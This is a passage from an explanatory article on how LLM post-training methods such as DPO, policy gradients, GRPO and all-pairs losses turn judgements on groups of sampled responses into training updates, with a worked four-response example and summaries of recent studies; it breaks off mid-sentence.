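# Training language models on groups of sampled responses: how comparisons are aggregated

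## Background: from one pair of responses to a group

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, so it can write different responses to the same prompt. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers often improve it by sampling several responses to one prompt, judging them, and adjusting the model so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely. The judgements may be scores, a ranking, or a division into right and wrong. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine the judgements on several responses into a single adjustment.

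Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical payoff. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes the response y to the prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. A reward is a number that scores a response. It often comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a reward model as a language model with an extra layer that returns one score for a prompt and a response. A reward can also come from a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade responses, or from an automatic check such as running a program's tests. A group is a set of responses to one prompt, and G is the number of responses in it.

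Rewards are imperfect, and a policy that chases an imperfect reward hard enough drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that are unlikely under π₀. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. According to Lambert, many recent training runs on reasoning tasks, where a program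 can check the answer, drop the penalty.

### One winner and one loser

The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the chance that one response beats another is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the data.

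Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for r gives the reward under which a given policy would be the best one. It equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Nobody can compute that extra term in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit score,

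u(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

and the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l is

−log σ(u(w) − u(l)).

The implicit score u is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that training has made less likely. Because u measures this change, a response can have a high u and still be very improbable.

One step of gradient descent on this loss pushes log π(w) up and log π(l) down, both with weight β σ(u(l) − u(w)). The weight is close to β when the pair is badly misordered and close to zero when the winner is already far ahead. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that the model could degenerate. A known weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both lose probability, as long as the loser loses more. Lambert reports that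 this happens in training and that its practical effect is still unclear.

### Rewards without pairs

The other route keeps the reward and applies reinforcement learning to it. The aim is to climb the gradient of the average reward, and the difficulty is that the average runs over responses the policy itself draws, so that a change in the parameters also changes which responses turn up. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π deals with this and gives the policy gradient:

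∇(average reward) = average over y drawn from π of r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

Each training step samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. REINFORCE, from 1992, is the basic algorithm of this kind.

Its estimates are very noisy, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, with rewards 11 and 10, and a single parameter θ, with σ(θ) the probability of the first response. At θ = 0 the two are equally likely, and the true slope of the average reward is 0.25. Sampling the first response gives the estimate 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling the second gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average to the correct 0.25, but each is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and one has the wrong sign. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards removes the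 noise, because the estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.25.

The number subtracted from the reward is called the baseline, and the result is the advantage. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give a short proof that subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient. For any constant b, the average of b ∇log π is b times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always one. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response it is applied to. In real problems, unlike the toy case, a good baseline reduces the noise without removing it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work of this kind, trains a second large network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs less computation because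 it takes the baseline from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, which already give a rough estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt.

When Wang and colleagues include the KL penalty in the derivation, the formula keeps its form, but the multiplier r(y) becomes r(y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which is r(y) − u(y). So the implicit score u(y) also appears in reinforcement learning. If r − u is the same for every response, the multiplier is a constant that acts like a baseline, and the policy doesn't change on average. DPO starts from this same relation between reward and policy.

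### Stored responses and fresh ones

The plain policy-gradient formula holds only for responses sampled from the current policy, so training is online, meaning that developers sample responses, score them, update the policy, and sample again. DPO has no such requirement. In its original offline form, developers sample pairs once from the reference policy, label them, and store them. Online versions of DPO also exist, since the loss and the source of the responses are separate choices. Their drawback is that a human or a reward model has to keep judging new samples during the run. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate a batch of responses with the current model before they start or resume training.

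*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek, compares the two sources directly. In two training runs, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was fine-tuned only on correct answers. One run sampled its answers from the initial model, and the other from the current model as training progressed. The results were similar early on, when the two sources were nearly the same model, but the online run later did clearly better on both benchmarks. For preference losses, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies that also favour online data, but defends further work on offline methods. One plausible reason for the online advantage is that a fixed set of comparisons can miss ranking mistakes that show up among the policy's own current responses, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. The same survey notes that online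 data is limited to what the policy can produce. Lambert considers DPO only slightly behind reinforcement learning, and thinks data quality often matters far more than the algorithm.

### One coefficient per response

DPO and the policy gradient look unrelated as formulas, but a training step has the same form in both. For a group of responses y₁ to y_G, the parameters move in the direction

c₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + … + c_G ∇log π(y_G | x)

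and the methods differ in the numbers c. Each c is the response's coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes the log-probability of the response up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size gives the strength of the push. *DeepSeekMath* set out this view for half a dozen methods, and Wang and colleagues later organised a whole survey around it. Ordinary fine-tuning on model answers gives every response a coefficient of 1. Fine-tuning on correct samples gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest. In REINFORCE the coefficient is the reward, or the advantage once there is a baseline. In DPO it is β σ(u(l) − u(w)) for the winner and the same number with a minus sign for the loser.

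The view extends to losses that mix many responses, including those that compare several winners with several losers. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) obtains each response's coefficient by differentiating the loss with respect to that response's implicit score. (The sign flips because the loss is minimised, and the definition of u contributes a factor of β.) The method computes all the coefficients in a first pass through the model, then treats them as fixed numbers in a second pass that handles the responses separately. This gives exactly the gradient of the original loss, and peak memory hardly grows with the size of the group.

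The equivalence holds for one step. That step changes the implicit scores, which in most schemes changes the coefficients too. A response's coefficient also doesn't fully determine how its probability changes. All responses share the same network, so updating on one affects the others, and a DPO winner can lose probability despite its positive coefficient. Many implementations also divide by response length, so a long and a short response with equal coefficients may be weighted differently per token.

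Some early evidence suggests that the pattern of coefficients matters. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO, whose coefficients vary with the reward and can be negative, did better than online fine-tuning only on correct answers. But the GRPO run used a trained reward model, while the fine-tuning run used a plain check of the final answer, so the improvement may not be due to the coefficients alone.

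### Four responses, and what a single pair leaves out

A small invented group makes it possible to compare schemes by arithmetic. Its four responses have these rewards and current implicit scores:

| Response | Reward | Implicit score u |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −2 |

With β = 1 for simplicity, the policy is now about 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy to write A, about a seventh as likely to write D, and equally likely to write C. The order is A, B, C, D by reward but A, C, B, D by implicit score. Training has so far put five of the six possible pairs in the right order, and only B and C are reversed.

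These eight numbers are enough to work out the coefficients. For the policy gradient with its KL penalty, the multipliers r − u are 8, 5, 3 and 4, and subtracting a baseline of 5 leaves 3 for A, 0 for B, −2 for C and −1 for D. D has the lowest reward, but the gradient pushes C down harder because the policy has already moved away from D and not yet from C.

A DPO pipeline typically cuts the group to two responses before training. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that standard implementations keep the most and least preferred responses and discard the others. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts, all scored by GPT-4. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the two-response version, which keeps the highest-scoring response and one of the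 other three, chosen at random.

Suppose we keep only A and D. Their implicit scores are 3 apart in the right direction, so the DPO coefficients are σ(−3) = 0.047 for A and −0.047 for D, while B and C have coefficients of zero. The step is tiny because the pair was already in the correct order. The misordered pair, B over C, would have had a weight of σ(1) = 0.73, about fifteen times as much, but it is no longer in the data. If the loser is chosen at random instead, the weight is 0.12 when B is chosen and 0.27 when C is, but A is always the winner, so B and C are never compared.

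Keeping only one pair also discards the spacing of the rewards. In the full group, A scores five points above the next best response, and the other three lie within two points of each other. From the pair alone, one cannot tell whether A was exceptionally good or D exceptionally bad. The plain DPO loss would not use that information anyway, because with the same implicit scores, rewards of 9 and 2 produce the same step as rewards of 9 and 8.

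Keeping only the best-against-worst pair has some merit. Leng and colleagues treat it as a stronger baseline than a random pair because it is the easiest to separate. A judge whose scores are off by about a point could easily swap B and C but would hardly ever swap A and D. The comparison between B and C, from which this policy has the most left to learn, is therefore also among the least trustworthy in the group. People who train reward models faced the same choice early and mostly kept every pair. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI trained its reward model on all the resulting pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, so scattering them through the dataset led to overfitting, and that averaging them within a single update solved the problem.

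DPO-style training can use B and C only if each is first labeled as preferred or rejected. B is hard to label because it is the second best of the four responses, but its reward is below the group's average of 4.5.

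## Deciding which responses win and which lose

Whether B is a winner depends on the rule that assigns the labels. The common rules give the four responses, with their rewards of 9, 4, 3 and 2, quite different roles:

| Rule | Winners | Losers | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below the group mean (4.5) | A | B, C, D | none |
| Top two against bottom two | A, B | C, D | none |
| Best against worst | A | D | B, C |
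| Best against a random other | A | B, C or D | the other two |
| One random pair | the better of the two | the worse of the two | the other two |

Automatic checks and judges' pairwise verdicts are not in the table because they do not start from these rewards.

### How the rules work

An automatic check labels each response separately. For a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the responses that match become winners. Leng and colleagues use this method in their online experiments, with eight responses per problem, so the number of winners varies from group to group. The label depends only on what the check tests. If A to D were solutions to a maths problem and only A and C had the right answer, C would be a winner and B a loser, even if a reward model ranked B higher. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface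 from before-and-after screenshots, pairs responses by their final verdict alone and warns that a correct verdict can come with an incorrect explanation.

A mean split compares each response's score with the group's mean. In the version Gupta and colleagues use, a response wins if it scores above the mean and loses if it scores at or below it. B loses under this rule because A's high score raises the mean. If A had scored below 7, the mean would have fallen below 4 and B would have won. Without A, the mean would be 3, so B would be the only winner and C, which scores exactly 3, would still lose. When rewards are just 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a mean split gives the responses in a mixed group the same labels as the check, because the group's mean lies between 0 and 1.

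A top-k rule fixes the number of winners in advance. In their offline experiments, Leng and colleagues collect responses from sixteen models, score them with a reward model, and for their smaller models take the top eight as winners and the bottom eight as losers. In the running example, a top-two rule makes B a winner, although B is five points behind A and only one ahead of C.

The pair rules select two responses directly. In a pair drawn at random from the example, A wins half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time, so the winner's average reward is 6.3. Any rule that always picks the best response as the winner raises this average to 9.

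A judge can compare two responses at a time without scoring them. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the current policy write several responses to each prompt, then ask a judge model to compare only selected pairs. These verdicts may not fit any ranking, because a judge may prefer B to C, C to D, and D to B. Swetha, Meng and colleagues note in *SMPRO* that judge models can also rank similar responses differently from one run to the next, even with the same prompt. Their method, for models that answer questions about images, doesn't use a judge. The model answers from the original image, a noisy copy and a noisier one, and training treats the three sets of answers as ranked in that order, with all answers within a set tied.

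### What the labels leave out

The win and lose labels drop the size of the reward gaps, which the plain DPO loss would not use anyway. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) states this formally for scores that are a weighted sum of two components: changing the weight has no effect on DPO until it changes the order of two responses. Of the rules in the table, only a mean split depends on more than the order of the rewards, because A's reward moves the threshold, but it also produces only win and lose labels. Gupta and colleagues restore some of the lost information in a weighted version of their loss.

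Splitting the responses also discards the order within each side. A mean split makes B, C and D all losers, so the data doesn't show that B is better than D. It also doesn't compare B with C, the one pair that the example policy has in the wrong order. The top-two split does compare them, and a random pair does so one time in six, but both rules then rely on a one-point difference in reward.

### Ties and near-ties

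Such small differences are common in real data. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, report that GPT-4 rated both responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback's preference pairs. If a developer still labels one response in such a pair as the winner, training gives that label the same weight as any other.

The form of the loss makes this worse. If judges would split evenly on a pair, the gap in implicit scores should be zero. But a dataset usually holds one verdict per pair, and with one verdict the loss −log σ(u(w) − u(l)) keeps falling however large the gap grows. The policy can thus learn a strong preference from an effectively random verdict. Nath and colleagues respond by switching off the comparison when two responses are equally good or equally poor. Training then only makes the nominal winner more likely if both are good, or the nominal loser less likely if both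 are poor.

A simpler remedy is to drop the doubtful cases. Leng and colleagues discard a prompt if the scores at the boundary between the top and bottom sets overlap. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that transcribe images of documents, forms all ten pairs from five responses and then filters them by score. For example, if the better response scores at least 900, the pair is kept when the gap is at least 200. The paper avoids small gaps on the grounds that they make the updates for the two responses similar, so making one more likely and the other less likely interferes with learning.

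*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a minimum gap, takes at most the four widest pairs per prompt, and allows no response to appear more than twice. In the running example, a minimum gap of two points leaves four eligible pairs and excludes the misordered pair, B against C. A wins three of the four, so the cap on appearances removes at least one. Without that cap, a single outstanding response can account for most of its prompt's pairs.

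### Which pair to take from many samples

Sampling costs less than human labelling, so a developer with a reward model can draw dozens or hundreds of responses to a prompt and still train on a single pair. The obvious pair is the best response and the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this remains a good choice as the number of samples grows. They used DPO to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by a reward model. Their main measure was the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model.

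Pairing the best response with the worst improved scores as the number of samples rose to twenty, but larger samples gave smaller gains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8% before this training. After it, the model scored 31.9% with two samples, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with twenty, then 43.0% with sixty and 42.0% with four hundred.

To find out which half of the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. They picked out seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven positions allow 21 pairings, and they trained each of the four models on every one. A smaller run with 400 samples shows the pattern most clearly. Here the winner is always the best response, and only the loser changes:

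| Loser's reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing a loser whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean, but in the table any loser from there up to the mean does about equally well. Results are worse when the loser is nearly as good as the winner, or is the very worst of several hundred samples. Their recipe takes the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five as the loser. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 below, which is still well inside the range that works. With this recipe, results improved for all four models as the number of samples rose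 from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

It is less clear why using the worst response as the loser hurts training. Best-against-worst training reached the lowest loss of the six pairings whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, which suggests that the responses in each pair were easy to tell apart and that the policy learned little from them that generalized. They also calculate that the expected gap between the best and worst of n normally distributed rewards grows roughly as 2s√(2 log n), where s is the standard deviation, and argue that a wide gap leaves the DPO loss with almost no gradient. But that gap is between the reward model's scores, and the DPO loss depends on implicit scores, which are all zero at the start of training whatever the rewards. Another possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is broken in some unusual way, and the policy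 learns to avoid a fault it rarely had.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that performance depends mostly on the quality of the winning response. Its experiments sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers, then vary either the winner or the loser while holding the other fixed. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the best response always the winner, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the loser went from the second-best tier to the worst. With the worst response always the loser, raising the winner from the second-lowest tier to the best increased the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. In a further comparison, using better winners while keeping the quality gap between winner and loser roughly constant added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with the same winners added about one.

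Part of the explanation is in the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If winners and losers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is proportional to

π₀ × (π_w / π_l)^(1/β)

Two sets of losers can lead to similar policies if they differ only in kinds of response that rarely win, because the ratio changes little where π_w is large. This agrees with a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, cited in the same paper, in which pairing the best response with the worst performed about as well as pairing it with a random one.

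A good winning response is not enough by itself, however. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gathered responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models, applied different selection rules to the same pool, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model with DPO on each resulting dataset. The gains below are averages over four benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The paper treats differences of 0.008 or more as significant.

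| How the pair was chosen | Gain |
|---|---|
| Two random responses | +0.046 |
| Best of four against a random one of the other three | +0.036 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | +0.111 |
| A large Qwen 3 model's response against a small one's | +0.137 |
| Two rules that tend to pair strong responses | +0.023 and +0.016 |

The last two rules come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. They found good responses, but the responses they paired differed little in quality, and training on these pairs worked less well than training on random pairs. A rule that finds the best response may therefore not produce useful pairs. The Qwen rule uses no judge and assumes that the larger model wrote the better response. It did well with DPO but much less well with two other preference losses.

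Pairing the best response with the worst worked well here with 30 candidates, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiments its results had worsened by 60 candidates. The sources of the responses may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly, so their worst response was a rare failure. In a pool from 30 models of very different sizes, the worst response is more likely to be a weak model's typical answer. The drawback of this rule is that a judge has to score all 30 responses. Melikidze and colleagues came close to its result or slightly exceeded it with two methods that predict the scores, choose a pair with a wide predicted gap, and have the judge evaluate only those two.

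These studies all selected pairs from stored responses. For online DPO, Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a rule, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain and, within them, the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score. In the running example it would choose A and D, and training on that pair changes the policy a lot only if the judge prefers D. The rule did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about twenty times as long. It clearly helped only with Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs but not when trained on pairs the rule chose.

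### Groups in which every response gets the same label

When a check passes or fails every response in a group, the group has no winner-loser pair for a preference loss to compare. GRPO gets no training signal from the rewards either, because every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *Q-Reflector* sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs to build an offline dataset and ended with 559 pairs. At least 321 inputs therefore produced no pair, either because the group lacked an eligible winner or loser, or because the correct label was in dispute.

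Rules based on fine-grained scores rarely have this problem. A mean split has no winners only if all the rewards are equal, and Gupta and colleagues suggest skipping the prompt in that case. Otherwise, even a group of four bad responses has a winner, and the comparison may reflect little more than noise in the reward model.

With an automatic check, the chance that all G responses pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. The table shows this chance for groups of eight, along with the average number of samples needed to see at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives that average as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

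| Pass rate | All eight agree | Samples until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 100 |

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement-learning system for language models, reports that the number of prompts with only correct responses kept rising as the policy improved. Fewer prompts in each batch then contributed to the update, and the gradient became weaker and noisier. DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's own experiment, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner.

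Dynamic sampling requires generating extra responses. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Some of the surplus samples were usable but didn't fit in the batch, so the model's developers saved them for the next one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct responses from a group and leave only inferior ones. However, DAPO's filter removes whole prompts rather than individual responses, so the cause of the result remains unclear.

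Filtering also changes the mix of prompts in a batch. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 50% pass rate is about thirteen times as likely to be kept as one with a 1% pass rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards a narrow band of problems of medium difficulty. But most of that bias exists without the filter, since the dropped groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient. If the replacement prompts come at random from the same pool, the average direction of the update stays the same. The update is larger and less noisy because every group in the batch now contributes to the gradient.

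Within each group that dynamic sampling keeps, the advantages still sum to zero, as they did before filtering. This bears on an argument in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which says that the policy mainly learns what to avoid when dynamic sampling is used on hard prompts. The paper's reason is that dynamic sampling multiplies the average push against wrong responses many times over while leaving the push towards right ones almost unchanged. The averages do change this way. When successes are rare, most wrong responses are in all-wrong groups with zero advantage, and removing those groups raises the average push against the wrong responses that remain.

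Other ways of refilling the batch do shift the balance between easy and hard prompts. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) drops the unanimous groups and then repeats the surviving prompts with the highest pass rates, which favours easier problems. The effect is small because the repeats only round the batch up to a multiple of the mini-batch size, for instance from 300 prompts to 320 when a mini-batch holds 64. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for harder prompts, so a problem the policy solves one time in a hundred is more likely to produce a winner.

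## Comparing every winner with every loser

Once a group has at least one winner and one loser, the all-pairs loss is the most direct extension of DPO. It applies the DPO loss to every pairing of a winner with a loser and takes the average. With m winners and n losers, the loss is

(1 / mn) × sum over all winners w and losers l of −log σ(u(w) − u(l))

With one winner and one loser, this is the DPO loss. The loss never compares two winners or two losers. *LiPO* (2024) describes a similar loss for ranked lists, in which every pair of responses contributes.

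### The push on each response

To find a response's coefficient, differentiate the loss with respect to its implicit score. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and σ(u(w) − u(l)) is the modelled chance that the winner beats the loser. A winner takes part in n of the mn pairs, one for each loser, so its coefficient is

(β / m) × average over the losers of (1 − modelled chance that the winner beats that loser)

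For a loser, the average is over the winners, n replaces m, and the sign is negative. Each pair adds as much to its winner's coefficient as it subtracts from its loser's, so the coefficients in a group sum to zero. Burges (2010) compares such coefficients to forces in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, an overview of algorithms for ranking web pages. In this comparison, each pair exerts equal and opposite forces on its two items, and each item moves according to the total force on it.

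At the first update, all implicit scores are zero, so every pair has the same weight, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out for DPO. In a group with one winner and seven losers, the winner's coefficient starts at β/2 and each loser's at −β/14.

The weights differ once the implicit scores have moved. In the running example, take A and B as winners and C and D as losers, with β = 1 and implicit scores of 1, −1, 0 and −2:

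| Pair | Gap in u | Modelled chance of the right order | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B over C | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The average loss is 0.50. Adding up the pushes for each response and dividing by four gives coefficients of about 0.08 for A, 0.25 for B, −0.25 for C and −0.08 for D. The misordered pair, B over C, accounts for 56% of the total push, while the best-separated pair, A over D, accounts for less than 4%.

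B therefore gets about three times the upward push of A, although A's reward is more than twice B's. The policy already ranks A above both losers but still ranks B below C.

As in DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's, falling to 0.007 at a gap of 5. When the loser scores higher, the weight approaches 1 but never exceeds it, which limits how much a badly misordered pair can outweigh the rest of the group.

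However, a mislabelled pair affects the loss in the same way as a misordered one. The largest push in the example comes from a pair whose rewards differ by only one point, so its label could be wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that when the labels are noisy verdicts, the average push equals the true chance that one response wins minus the modelled chance. If judges preferred B to C 60% of the time, and training drew a fresh verdict at each step, the average push on that pair would be 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33, and it would fall to zero once the modelled chance reached 60%. A fixed top-two split always makes B the winner, so the push starts at 0.73 and never quite reaches zero.

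Burges notes that RankNet, a ranking method with the same pairwise loss, can also train on circular verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This works because each verdict adds its own term to the gradient.

### Why the average is less noisy than a random pair

A simpler scheme draws one winner and one loser at random from each group and applies DPO to that pair. Leng and colleagues use it as their baseline and prove that the all-pairs gradient has the same mean and equal or lower variance.

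Let g be the gradient from the random pair, ḡ the all-pairs gradient for the same group, and μ the average of g over all prompts, groups and choices of pair. Within a given group, each of the mn pairs is equally likely, so the average of g is ḡ. Averaging again over groups shows that ḡ also has average μ. Now split the error of the random-pair gradient into two parts:

g − μ = (ḡ − μ) + (g − ḡ)

Within a group, ḡ − μ is fixed and g − ḡ averages to zero. The cross term therefore disappears when we square both sides and take the average:

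average of |g − μ|² = average of |ḡ − μ|² + average of |g − ḡ|²

The last term is the noise from choosing a pair at random. It cannot be negative, so the all-pairs gradient is never noisier than the random-pair gradient. This is a case of the Rao-Blackwell theorem: replacing an estimate with its average given some of the data never raises its variance.

In the example, a random pair leaves B out half the time, which gives B a coefficient of 0. It matches B with C a quarter of the time, for a coefficient of 0.73, and with D a quarter of the time, for 0.27. B's coefficient therefore averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.30, while the all-pairs loss gives 0.25 every time. In a training run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Leng and colleagues found that the all-pairs gradient was smaller and steadier in overall size than the random-pair gradient. They caution that this result is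 consistent with the proof but doesn't measure the variance directly.

Reducing the variance of a gradient estimate can speed up training. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) explains that lower variance increases the expected drop in the loss from one step. But both schemes descend the same loss on average, so the proof is no reason to expect a better policy at the minimum. The proof also compares the schemes at the same parameters, whereas separate training runs soon reach different ones. Optimisers such as AdamW scale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, so two methods with the same average gradient can still take different steps on average.

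The proof also doesn't account for compute. With sixteen responses in a group, an all-pairs step on one prompt backpropagates through as many responses as a step that uses one random pair from each of eight prompts. Using eight independent prompts divides the whole variance by eight, while all-pairs on a single prompt removes only the part due to the choice of pair. For the same amount of backpropagation, all-pairs is less noisy only if that part is more than seven times as large as the rest. All-pairs becomes more attractive when prompts are scarce, or when generating and scoring responses takes more compute than training on them.

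The argument also applies only to pairs drawn uniformly from winners and losers. A best-against-worst rule has a different average gradient, so the theorem can't be used to rank it against all-pairs. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) observes that pairing the best response with a random other one is equivalent, on average, to a loss that compares the best response with each of the others.

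Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested that last case in *MPPO*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, using pairwise losses without a reference policy. They scored each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead of u. The table gives the model's rating out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks, and its win rate against an early version of GPT-4 on the 500 harder prompts of Arena-Hard.

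| Comparisons in the loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Best against each of the other three | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| Every pair among the four | 5.72 | 14.6% |

The second loss is exactly three times the average of the first over the random choice of loser, so its gradient has the same average direction with less noise. Yet its Arena-Hard result is far worse. The factor of three can act like a higher learning rate, which may explain part of the drop.

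These results are weaker evidence about the DPO version of all-pairs. Xie and colleagues used a score that always lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between two scores never exceeds 1 and the modelled chance of the right order stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Even well-separated pairs therefore keep contributing to training. With implicit scores, such pairs do stop contributing, and Leng and colleagues found that all-pairs usually did better than random pairs.

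Other evidence suggests that developers can leave out many pairs with little loss in performance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites earlier work in which training only on pairs with a clear gap in ratings worked better than training on all of them. In the paper's own runs, raising the minimum gap from one point to five reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, while the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. None of these runs used every pair, so they don't test training on all pairs.

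### From reward models to policies

All-pairs training began with reward models such as InstructGPT's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, explains why scattering a prompt's comparisons across updates led to overfitting. Nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons, so each response could be used in eight separate updates during one pass over the data, and the reward model already tended to overfit after a single pass. Keeping a prompt's comparisons together also let the reward model process each response only once, and greatly improved its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Lambert adds that averaging the losses from each prompt's comparisons stops prompts with more responses from dominating.

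Grouping a prompt's comparisons in one batch is still typical, according to Lambert, and no variant of the pairwise loss has replaced the basic one as the standard. Llama 2's developers required a larger gap in scores when labellers had expressed a stronger preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement because its benefit shrank with scale. The source of the comparisons has changed more, and many developers now use judge models to produce preference data. But dedicated reward models still tend to do better on tests of reward modelling.

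Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied a pairwise penalty to the policy itself, as a simpler substitute for PPO. They scored each response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. For every pair with different rewards, the penalty was

max(0, score of the worse response − score of the better response)

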